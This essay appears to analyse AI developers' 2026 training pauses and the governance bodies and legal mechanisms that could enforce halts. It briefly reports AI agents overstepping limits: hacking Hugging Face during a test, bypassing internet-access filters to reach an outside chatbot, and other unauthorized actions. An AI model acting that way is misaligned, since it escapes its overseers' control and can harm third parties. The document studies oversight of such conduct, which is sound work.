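In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test that did not involve Hugging Face. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI later paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

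OpenAI also came close to testing its promise to stop developing a "Critical" model until the safeguards caught up. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out this level for GPT-6 Astra, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached the level in cybersecurity, and two days later it began releasing the model with the most dangerous capabilities restricted. OpenAI may well have kept its promise, but outsiders have little except its word for this, because the company itself ran the model, built the safeguards and judged them good enough.

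A different incident led to a wider halt. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around the filters on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Inference means running a trained model. OpenAI soon also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

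Anthropic's summer pause followed two incidents reported in late July. In one of them, its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorized actions. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic's own announcement described a narrower pause, covering higher-risk training environments, so some training presumably continued.

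The earliest of these delays may have set its developer back the most. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a personal blog about software, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June. He thought the delay had probably given up a significant part of a several-month lead.

These companies had strong reasons to stop apart from keeping a promise. A developer whose agents have just attacked another company has to fix its controls before they do it again, and the incident raises its estimate of the danger. In the earlier notation, *p* had gone up, and stopping for only a few weeks kept *C* small. The August halts at OpenAI and Anthropic also probably overlapped, so neither company fell far behind the other. That fits the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each firm will hold back if the other does, but the companies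 would have behaved much the same way if each had stopped only because of its own security problems.

### Experiments or commitments?

Amodei wrote two essays about slowing down that autumn. In the first, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he proposed a slower pace but stressed that this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress." The only step he committed Anthropic to taking alone was admitting embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company with employee-like access. In the second, published on 30 November, he went further and described actions Anthropic had already taken.

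The largest of these was the delay in pretraining, the long first stage of training a model. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January because it had decided that its next generation of models needed better security and alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) than it had at the time. Amodei emphasized that no incident had prompted the delay, which sets it apart from the summer halts. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* adds that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

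Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research aimed at making future models more capable. This is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. Research on alignment, security and safety is exempt, and Anthropic itself will have to decide which projects qualify. If it trained such a model every three months, the newest one would be unavailable for capability research about 15% of the time, and researchers could use the previous one during the wait. Amodei would like the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

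In the terms used at the start, the pretraining delay and the 14-day wait are plans rather than commitments, since Anthropic could change them without breaking its word. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the wait as experimental, and Tech Trenches reports that Amodei calls it an experiment. Amodei's essay introduces all of Anthropic's voluntary actions as "first steps" that "we hope to formalize over time." Anthropic has partly carried out its decision to delay pretraining.

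The essay comes closer to a pause promise in a parenthetical remark. Amodei calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop." That would be a good reason to stop, but the promise depends on a change in the company's beliefs, which nobody outside could detect. The old policy's capability thresholds had faults but were easier to check.

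Anthropic has at least used its six-week pause to improve security. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects and has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Anthropic also says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. These sunk costs are useful because better security now makes a later pause shorter. They also weaken the argument that stopping alone achieves nothing, since Anthropic evidently thought a six-week pause was worthwhile.

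In early November, METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). If each new model takes 26 weeks and a six-week delay stretches this to 32, the company would still be moving at about 1.6 times the previous year's pace, even if all progress stopped during the delay.

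### What the stock market listing changes

One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and moved on to the next stage of its normal cycle, which would leave the machines just as busy. Another thought that an employee would expose such a public deception. Neither could settle the question, because no outsider had seen the original November schedule.

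The listing provided better evidence than the essay. Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October and, according to Tech Trenches, told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month." False statements in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits, so outsiders have some reason to believe the claim. The filing also shows that Anthropic had made the decision more than a month before Amodei presented it to the public. But securities law only punishes a company for misdescribing its plans and doesn't require it to continue a pause.

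Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Until then, only a limited number of investors could sell, and there was no daily share price. By the end of the month the company was worth about $1.3 trillion, so a 1% fall could cost its shareholders, including many employees, $13 billion within hours. The earlier example of an investor who buys cheaply during a pause and then urges the board to launch is also more realistic now that anyone can buy the shares.

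The first test was mild, because shareholders have yet to see a pause that costs them a quarter's growth. The shares had recently dipped below their initial price of $83, and rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the essay, to $98.85, as The Straits Times reports. The rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay, because index funds had to buy the stock that day and investors had known about the delay since October. Anthropic had also kept selling. It released updated versions of Fable and Mythos ten days before the listing, although by the time of the essay it had paused the general release of new frontier models.

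### The promise to let evaluators in

Embedded evaluators, as the September essay described them, would verify that a company was following its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training as well as its finished models. An evaluator with that role could have confirmed the pretraining delay. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on the same day, 12 September, that OpenAI would match the commitment.

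On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI can withhold material and chooses which staff to make available |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
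| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | It covers one run, and less than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | It cannot publish results about models used only internally |

This is much less than an employee's access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the program "much more restrictive" than what Altman had promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the assessors' teams. The engagements are also short. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, and Apollo's six-person team will stay for four months.

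thezvi, a newsletter by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, makes the most serious objection: none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That is the job that matters most for a pause promise, because an outsider who studies one training run can't say whether another is going on down the hall. Three former OpenAI safety researchers also regard the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled asking colleagues why outside assessors were still negotiating over small improvements in access when Altman had already promised so much more. OpenAI had recently fired all three, ostensibly over how they shared information in an outside collaboration, so they have a grievance as well as inside knowledge.

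The agreements have some value. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says OpenAI agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can tell readers that it refused. Outsiders will therefore know about some of the gaps, which is more than they usually know when a company reports on itself.

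OpenAI calls this a first phase and may widen the access later. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company linked the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September and that commits them to less than Altman had offered. Anthropic, which made the pledge first, has worked with METR since October. But thezvi judges in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the promise of employee-like access has "not entirely survived contact with reality" at either company, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

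### How much a few short halts can prove

The 2026 halts by OpenAI and Anthropic refute the claim that competition prevents a leading developer from stopping anything, since both companies remained at the front of the industry. The halts are much weaker evidence that either company would keep a long pause.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a company would keep a pause going for a year under commercial pressure. After an embarrassing incident, a company that would last the year might halt work for a few weeks 90% of the time, and one that wouldn't might halt 70% of the time. Seeing such a halt should raise the observer's estimate only to 56%. Several halts in one summer are weaker evidence than the same number of independent halts, because the same alarm prompted most of them.

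The companies also choose what to report. Developers have more reason to announce a halt than to disclose that they cut one short. Outsiders also don't know how often a company had cause to stop but carried on. ITPro reports that California has sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control." If he can prove that in court, documents from the case may show how many of those incidents led anyone to stop work.

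Anthropic's January deadline could be a stronger test. If its security work is late and a rival has just released a better model, extending the delay would be expensive, so a company that didn't mean what it said would be much less likely to do it. METR could tell the public whether the extension was real, if Anthropic gave it enough access to see which training runs were under way.

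## Who holds the halt decision inside AI companies

Amodei could have started pretraining in November but chose not to. If he changes his mind about the delay, someone else at Anthropic would need the power to hold him to it. The same goes for Altman at OpenAI and Hassabis at Google DeepMind. The companies' documents name several people and bodies that might do this, but some of them work for the executives they would have to stop.

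### Anthropic's officer and its board

Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees compliance with its safety policy. Under the October 2024 version, the officer and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, decided whether to deploy a model and had to inform the board before going ahead. The first two officers were Sam McCandlish and, from October 2024, Jared Kaplan. Both are co-founders, and each had more than 240 million shares at the end of September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At about $99 a share, the price after Amodei's November essay, each holding was worth about $24 billion, as was Amodei's. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, but a 10% fall in the share price would still cost each of these three men nearly $500 million of what he plans to keep.

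Version 3.0 keeps the officer. Williams and Freund mention no fixed term for him, no protection from dismissal, and no duty to publish his disagreements with the chief executive. Staff can report suspected violations anonymously, and those with ordinary clearance can read the company's Risk Reports without redactions.

Anthropic can launch a model without its board's approval, though Williams and Freund suggest requiring approval for models above a certain capability. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust both have to approve the Risk Report only when the company goes ahead partly because the model would add little to the danger that rivals already create. A second opinion is useful here because a company tempted to launch would probably make that argument. But the company also writes the report, so it can avoid the requirement by justifying the launch with a different argument.

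The board also has a safety and risk committee. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, its members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The article does not mention the committee having any power to stop a launch.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust and the seventh director

Anthropic set up the Trust in 2023 to protect its mission from commercial pressure. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) reports that the Trust has five members, including the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, none of whom own Anthropic stock. They hold one special share, which has no financial value but lets them elect and remove directors.

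*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus denies the Trust any authority over daily management or strategy. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the Trust also cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. To stop a launch, it would have to persuade its directors to act or replace them with others who would.

La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* describes how Anthropic's seven directors are chosen after the listing. The Trust elects three. Shareholders elect three more, and the co-founders together control 50.1% of the shareholder vote however many new shares the company sells. The Trust nominates the seventh director, but it can't appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control.

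Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally wants independent directors to choose nominees, but it exempts a company if somebody controls a majority of its board seats. The Trust controls a majority of Anthropic's, so the Trust's own power allows a founder to sit on the committee that can block one of the Trust's nominees.

If the Trust's three directors want to halt a training run and the shareholders' three want to continue, the seventh director decides. If he sides with the founders, the Trust can't replace him without their committee's consent. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor quoted by La Nación, likewise says that the Trust may be unable to remove a majority. But the rule also protects the seventh director if he votes for a halt, because the founders ordinarily can't remove him without the Trust. Once appointed, he may therefore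 be the most independent director, although the founders are unlikely to approve anyone they expect to vote against them.

Control of a board can depend as much on whether its seats are filled as on the rules for filling them. Before the listing, the Trust could elect four of the seven directors, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong. One of the four had resigned in May, and by early October the Trust had not replaced him. The Trust had therefore lost its majority, with three directors on each side and the chief executive entitled to break ties.

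Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor quoted by The Irish Times, said the changes before the listing "watered down" the Trust's authority without fundamentally changing the company's governance. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the Trust if employees support them. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so the founders can't appoint friendlier ones, but a trustee who loses the others' support could be out within a year. The agreement that governs the Trust was still unpublished in October, and loops presumes the agreement lets some large majority of shareholders dissolve the Trust.

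The founders' control could last for many years. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, it lapses 450 days after the number of eligible founders has stayed below three for 90 consecutive days. Other events can also end it, such as the dissolution of the company through which the founders vote. The Trust would keep its right to elect directors after the founders' control ends.

### OpenAI after its restructuring

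OpenAI gave a committee the power to halt a release, and confirmed that power in written agreements with two state governments. In October 2025 the nonprofit that controlled the company became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The Foundation kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

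OpenAI accepted these terms to settle the concerns of the attorneys general of California and Delaware, so it can't drop them just by publishing a new safety framework, as Anthropic could with its pause promise. On safety and security questions, OpenAI's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. At the time of the restructuring, he was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. Every other Foundation director, including Altman, sat on both boards. The other committee members could therefore approve a business plan that depended on a launch and later have to judge whether the launch was safe.

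Most decisions are made below board level. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of senior employees appointed by management reviews test results and makes recommendations. The chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision, which the board can reverse. The framework does not require management to tell the public when it rejects the group's advice. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules, so these roles may have changed.

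Altman himself received no shares in the restructuring. The employees who advise him usually do have shares.

### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind belongs entirely to Alphabet, Google's parent company, so it has no board or shareholders of its own to protect a halt. Its Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 says that when a model reaches an alert threshold, bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council will review the response plan. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can.) The framework doesn't say how long council members serve, who can remove them, or what happens if Alphabet's management disagrees.

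When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders obtained a promise of an ethics board, whose members Google never named. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that they later spent years negotiating for more independence through a separate legal structure, until Google ended the talks. Alphabet's chief executive can therefore still remove Hassabis as head of the laboratory. Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have authority over both men because they hold a majority of Alphabet's votes.

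### How these posts compare with a central banker's

The table loosely applies three tests from the central bank index (term of office, dismissal and override) to positions at the AI companies. It is based on published documents and press accounts.

| Post | Term | Dismissal | Override | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Not stated | Not stated | Weak: shared the decision with the chief executive under the 2024 policy | Billions of dollars for both known holders |
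| Anthropic's Trust | Weak: one year | Fairly strong: trustees elect one another, but the full rules are unpublished | Weak: cannot order a halt | No shares |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Weak: set by management | Weak: management chooses the members | Weak: the chief executive decides | Usually shares |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Not stated | Middling: depends on the Foundation's board | Fairly strong: can halt a release | Not stated |
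| Google DeepMind's councils | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated, but Alphabet owns the company | Usually Alphabet shares |

OpenAI's committee has the clearest power to order a halt. That power covers releases, but it is less clear that the committee could stop a training run or internal use of a model. Anthropic's trustees are better protected from management and have no shares to lose, but they can act only through directors.

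None of the posts comes with a rule that management must publish any decision to override the person who holds it, whereas the British Treasury must publish any order it gives the Bank of England.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

A body can do well on tests like these and still lose. In November 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and investors had no vote. The nonprofit's board had six members: Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders (Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner). Nobody outside the board could remove a director or reverse the board's decisions. On 17 November, Sutskever and the outsiders dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned.

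Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computers, but it learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. Two days later its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, then signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board resigned. Late on 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board, which kept only D'Angelo from the old one.

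The board's legal authority never changed, but by the end the company's staff would no longer follow its orders. Employees had been about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead if the company collapsed. Microsoft's offer also made it safe to leave. People who resign in protest usually have to worry about finding another job and whether anyone else will leave, but the employees who signed the letter said Microsoft had assured them that there were jobs for everyone.

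Microsoft already had broad rights to use OpenAI's technology, so if OpenAI's staff had joined it, it could have continued much of the work. The directors could have let OpenAI collapse, but that would not have stopped the research.

Another reading is that the board lost because it explained itself badly. It gave employees no example of Altman's dishonesty, so they had little reason to side with it. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to OpenAI's summary of March 2024, the firm found that the directors had acted within their authority but had moved quickly, without warning the people most affected or giving Altman a chance to respond. It also found that they had not dismissed him over the safety of OpenAI's products or the pace of development. Employees were therefore defending their chief executive and their shares, and nobody had asked them to accept a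 halt.

Toner later said that the directors had kept their plans secret because they expected Altman to undermine them if he found out. In May 2024 she gave some of the examples that the board had not given in November, including that it had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had been released. Some employees might have hesitated if they had heard this at the time, but they would still have stood to lose the share sale.

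Both readings are probably right in part. A board that orders a halt can point to a test result and doesn't have to remove a popular chief executive, so it may get more support than OpenAI's directors did. The episode is little evidence of how staff would react to a well-explained pause, but much better evidence that legal authority is not enough when a partner can hire the team and already has the computers.

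Anthropic faces the same danger. Amazon and Google hold shares without general voting rights, but Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI either. According to Wall Street Journal figures that thezvi quotes, Anthropic plans to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services and $110 billion on Amazon's, whether or not it uses them. Google also has its own frontier laboratory and could hire engineers who were unhappy about a halt. Anthropic shows staff unredacted Risk Reports, which could help because employees who had already read about the risks would be easier to persuade that a halt was needed.

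### Who has delayed a release

In the clearest early example of a delay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, decided to hold back the company's first Claude model. It had finished training by the summer of 2022, but he wanted more safety testing and feared that releasing it would set off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* estimates that waiting probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and quotes Amodei as saying, "I suspect it was the right thing to do." Amodei kept his post, but nobody else was responsible for making him wait, and Anthropic then had about 50 employees and no public shareholders.

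The public record contains no clear case of an independent body ordering a halt. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve major releases. But Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in late 2022, and later acknowledged that the board had not reviewed the tests first. When the Associated Press asked Kolter in November 2025 whether his committee had ever stopped or changed a release, he declined to say because its proceedings are confidential. Public accounts of the 2026 halts mostly credit the companies and leave unclear whether Kolter's committee or Anthropic's Trust insisted on any of them.

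The committee may be strong despite this silence, because managers who expect it to object may delay a model before submitting it. Outsiders can't distinguish such a committee from one that approves everything. Kolter could resolve much of the doubt without revealing secrets by publishing how many releases his committee has reviewed and how many it has delayed.

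## Which features AI developers could copy

There is no clear example of an independent halt to study, so one way to compare possible arrangements is to test each against the same hypothetical case. Suppose a developer finishes training a model on day 0 and finds that it meets the trigger for a pause. The safeguards will take 120 days, and a rival will have an equally good model on day 90. The developer is also raising $20 billion in a funding round that closes on day 60. Investors will value the company at $250 billion if it launches the model before then and $200 billion if it doesn't, so a launch would let it sell 8% of its shares instead of 10%. The 2% it keeps would be worth $5 billion.

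The company could have prepared for this by making its safety policy slow to weaken, protecting an officer who can order a halt, promising to pause if its rivals do, or accepting a fixed wait after every new model.

### A policy that takes time to weaken

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, regulates how large developers change their safety policies. It defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (Mayer Brown, 2025). A company that develops such models and has more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and review it at least once a year. If the company makes a "material modification" to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The law doesn't define "material modification" (DLA Piper, 2025), so developers have some room to decide that a change doesn't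 count.

SB 53 therefore requires developers to explain changes to their frameworks publicly, but doesn't make them wait before acting on those changes. The developer in the example could apparently weaken its framework and launch the model on day 1, then publish its reasons on day 31.

A developer could impose the delay on itself by stating in its framework that any weakening of the framework, or any change to this clause, takes effect 90 days after publication. Since SB 53 requires developers to comply with their own frameworks, California could then probably sue a company that launched early. Morrison Foerster (2025) notes that the state's attorney general enforces the law through civil penalties and that the law protects whistleblowers. But the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, a five-thousandth of what the developer would gain. The delay would therefore have to work mainly through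 publicity, by giving staff, customers and legislators three months to object.

A 90-day delay outlasts the funding round, so the $5 billion no longer tempts the company. But the rival releases its model on day 90, when the company may launch and its safeguards are still a month from completion. A 180-day delay would leave time to finish the safeguards, but after a false alarm it would keep a harmless model off the market for six months. The company could let an outside evaluator shorten the delay when the trigger was plainly a mistake.

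If a developer must observe a waiting period before weakening its pause policy, it can give notice early when it expects to meet the conditions for a pause. A developer that gives notice every quarter will always have a weaker policy close to taking effect. A limit of one weakening a year would largely prevent this. A developer could also reinterpret the policy without changing its text, which no waiting period prevents.

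A company can also get around the law by keeping two documents. According to thezvi, Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, which he takes as a sign that it will submit one document for the law and a different one "for real." There is an innocent reason for the split, since a company may promise more in a document that can't lead to a fine. But a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy may fall outside SB 53, so a waiting period needs to be in the document the law covers to have legal force.

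State enforcement could also disappear. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* mentions a draft bill from Anthropic, reported in October, that would have overridden state AI laws. Amodei now says a federal law should set a minimum and let states go further.

### An officer who can say no

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer now signs off on risk assessments before more powerful training runs, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), a partisan website's hostile summary of Amodei's November essay. A sign-off protects the public only if the officer can refuse without losing his job. A developer could give him a four-year term, pay him in cash instead of shares, and let someone outside management decide whether there are grounds to dismiss him. His term should also continue until any halt he has ordered is over, so that the company can't wait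 for him to leave.

The chief executive could still overrule him, as the government can overrule the central banker in Lohmann's model, but would first have to publish a signed statement giving the date, the AI model and the kind of danger. The details would go only to a regulator, because publicly explaining how an AI model helps with weapons could itself be dangerous.

In the example, the chief executive would have to publish this statement while investors were studying the company. Some of them might welcome the override. Lawyers would be more worried, because anyone the model later harmed could show a court that the company had ignored its own officer. Suppose the model has a 2% chance of causing $50 billion in damage, and the published override raises the victims' chance of winning from 30% to 80%. The company can then expect to pay an extra

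0.02 × 0.5 × $50 billion = $0.5 billion.

That is only a tenth of what it would gain by launching, so publication alone would not keep the halt in place. Requiring the statement to appear 60 days before the launch might, because the override would then come too late for the funding round.

A company could evade the officer most easily by not asking him, for example by calling a new model an update of one he has already approved. It could also appoint someone who rarely objects. In either case, the company would have no override to publish.

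### Pausing if the others do

Under both of these arrangements, the developer loses its lead because its rival carries on. *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes a scheme to prevent this. A developer whose model failed a set of tests for dangerous capabilities would stop training and deploying it. Other developers would be notified and would stop work on similar models, restrict access to those already in use, and hold back related research. Everyone would resume once the developer understood the danger and had met a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one that set off the pause.

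They describe four versions.

| Version | Who checks | What a developer risks by carrying on |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | The public and whistleblowers | Bad publicity |
| Contract between developers | The other developers | A contractual penalty |
| One auditor for all | The auditor | A breach of its audit agreement |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | Fines |

Alaga and Schuett eventually want a legal requirement, but they think the shared auditor is close to the best compromise between what would be useful and what developers would accept.

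If the rival pauses too, the developer is still three months ahead on day 120, and investors have less reason to lower its valuation. But the rival's unfinished model doesn't have the dangerous capability yet, so the rival can argue that the model isn't "similar," a word the proposal doesn't define. Developers might also cause false alarms. A leader could trigger a pause to stop its competitors from advancing, and if each company had its own auditor, a company that was behind could trigger one to catch up.

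Companies that rent out computing power might enforce a pause, since they could cut off a customer that trained models during it. Some of these companies, such as Google, also compete with their customers, so they would be much keener to enforce a pause against others than to observe it themselves.

A promise to pause only if everybody else does may never take effect. Tech Trenches described an Anthropic pledge of this kind, made in June 2026, as "a pledge that never has to be kept." If a developer has five rivals and each independently has an 80% chance of joining, the chance that all five join is only 33%. It would be better for the promise to name only the two or three rivals close enough to matter.

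In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies signed a public letter about the same problem, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,171 signatures, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signers wrote that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing development across the industry, but they didn't promise to pause if others did. One of them, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, added that AI companies should start designing these tools before the government gets involved.

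The letter makes it harder for a chief executive to claim that his staff would never accept a joint pause. But people risked very little by signing it, and it gives companies no information about what their rivals are doing. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI complains that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, and says its September pause had "a real competitive cost".

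OpenAI has begun publishing its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and proposes to base shared capability thresholds on it. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures. The proposal also doesn't specify who would check compliance or what would happen after a breach. A developer that relied on it could therefore pause and not learn until months later that a rival had continued.

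### The antitrust problem

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to unreasonable restraints of trade, and a joint slowdown can look like an agreement to produce less. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that existing protections for joint research only partly cover such agreements. Slashdot's *Lawsuit Says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI And Google Made Illegal Agreement* (2026) reports that in September four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action accusing the four companies of illegally agreeing to slow down.

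Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging," meaning it would protect the leading companies from new competitors.

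Officials have been friendlier to cooperation on safety than to an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety. Companies can also ask the department to review a plan in advance. But the closest precedent, the department's 2014 guidance on cybersecurity, covers exchanging technical information about threats. It doesn't settle whether competitors may agree on when to train or release a product, as a joint pause would require.

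Lawyers disagree about how antitrust law applies to agreements to slow down. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* quotes David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, who argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and so help competition. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies hurt their own case by talking about slowing down, when they could have announced joint safety procedures that would delay releases as a consequence.

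Carmakers that had worked together on cleaner engines agreed not to do better than the law required, and the European Commission fined them about $1 billion for it. The case suggests that a shared rule for AI developers should set only a minimum and leave each company free to be more careful.

Alaga and Schuett suggest that developers could reduce the antitrust risk by making their promises separately, or by dealing with an auditor instead of one another. This may help, but it isn't a complete defense. American courts held Apple liable for organizing a conspiracy among book publishers through separate, similar contracts. Getting Justice Department approval before a pause is triggered would be much safer, since the developer in the example has no time to seek it afterwards.

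### A wait that nobody has to order

Amodei wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model before using it to improve later frontier models. They could still use the model for safety work during that time. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Diario TI. In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*, Gupta quotes Amodei comparing the wait to "a control rod," which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

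The end of training triggers the wait, so nobody has to prove that the model is dangerous or persuade a chief executive to stop. The wait also ends on a known date unless the agency intervenes, which makes it similar to the time lock on a bank vault.

In the example, the developer could still sell its model from day 0, so the wait would hardly affect the funding round. (Amodei separately proposes that regulators should be able to block releases.) The wait would mainly affect research. If the developer trains a frontier model every three months, a 60-day wait keeps each new model out of capability research for about two-thirds of the time until the next one arrives. A 90-day wait keeps it out for nearly all of that time, so researchers would almost always be using the previous model. Freedom Bunker reports an estimate by METR that perhaps 80% of a recent speedup at Anthropic came from AI doing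 AI research. The wait therefore restricts the right activity, although nobody knows how much slower the work would be with the previous model.

A company that waited 90 days alone could lose its whole lead. A law would make its rivals wait too, unless they were in another country. Amodei would pair the wait with controls on chip exports to China, to make it harder for Chinese developers to catch up in that time.

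Only the company knows when training ended, and it could delay the end indefinitely by training the model a little more each week while researchers used it. The law could instead count time from when the computing power used in training passes a set amount. The company could also give the regulator a hash of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, so that an inspector could later tell which model the researchers had used.

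The phrase "much more capable" leaves another gap. If the law covered only improvements of 10% or more on some scale, a developer could make five improvements of 9%, for a total of 54%, without ever having to wait. Measuring each model against the last one that completed a wait would prevent this. The exemption for safety work is harder to police, because some methods make a model both safer and more capable, such as training it on people's ratings of its answers. An evaluator who could read the research logs might at least challenge the worst abuses of the exemption.

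Ending a waiting period set by law would take an act of Congress. The agency would be more vulnerable, because after *Slaughter* the president could probably fire its head for extending the wait. Some critics want much more than a delay. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

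### How the arrangements fit together

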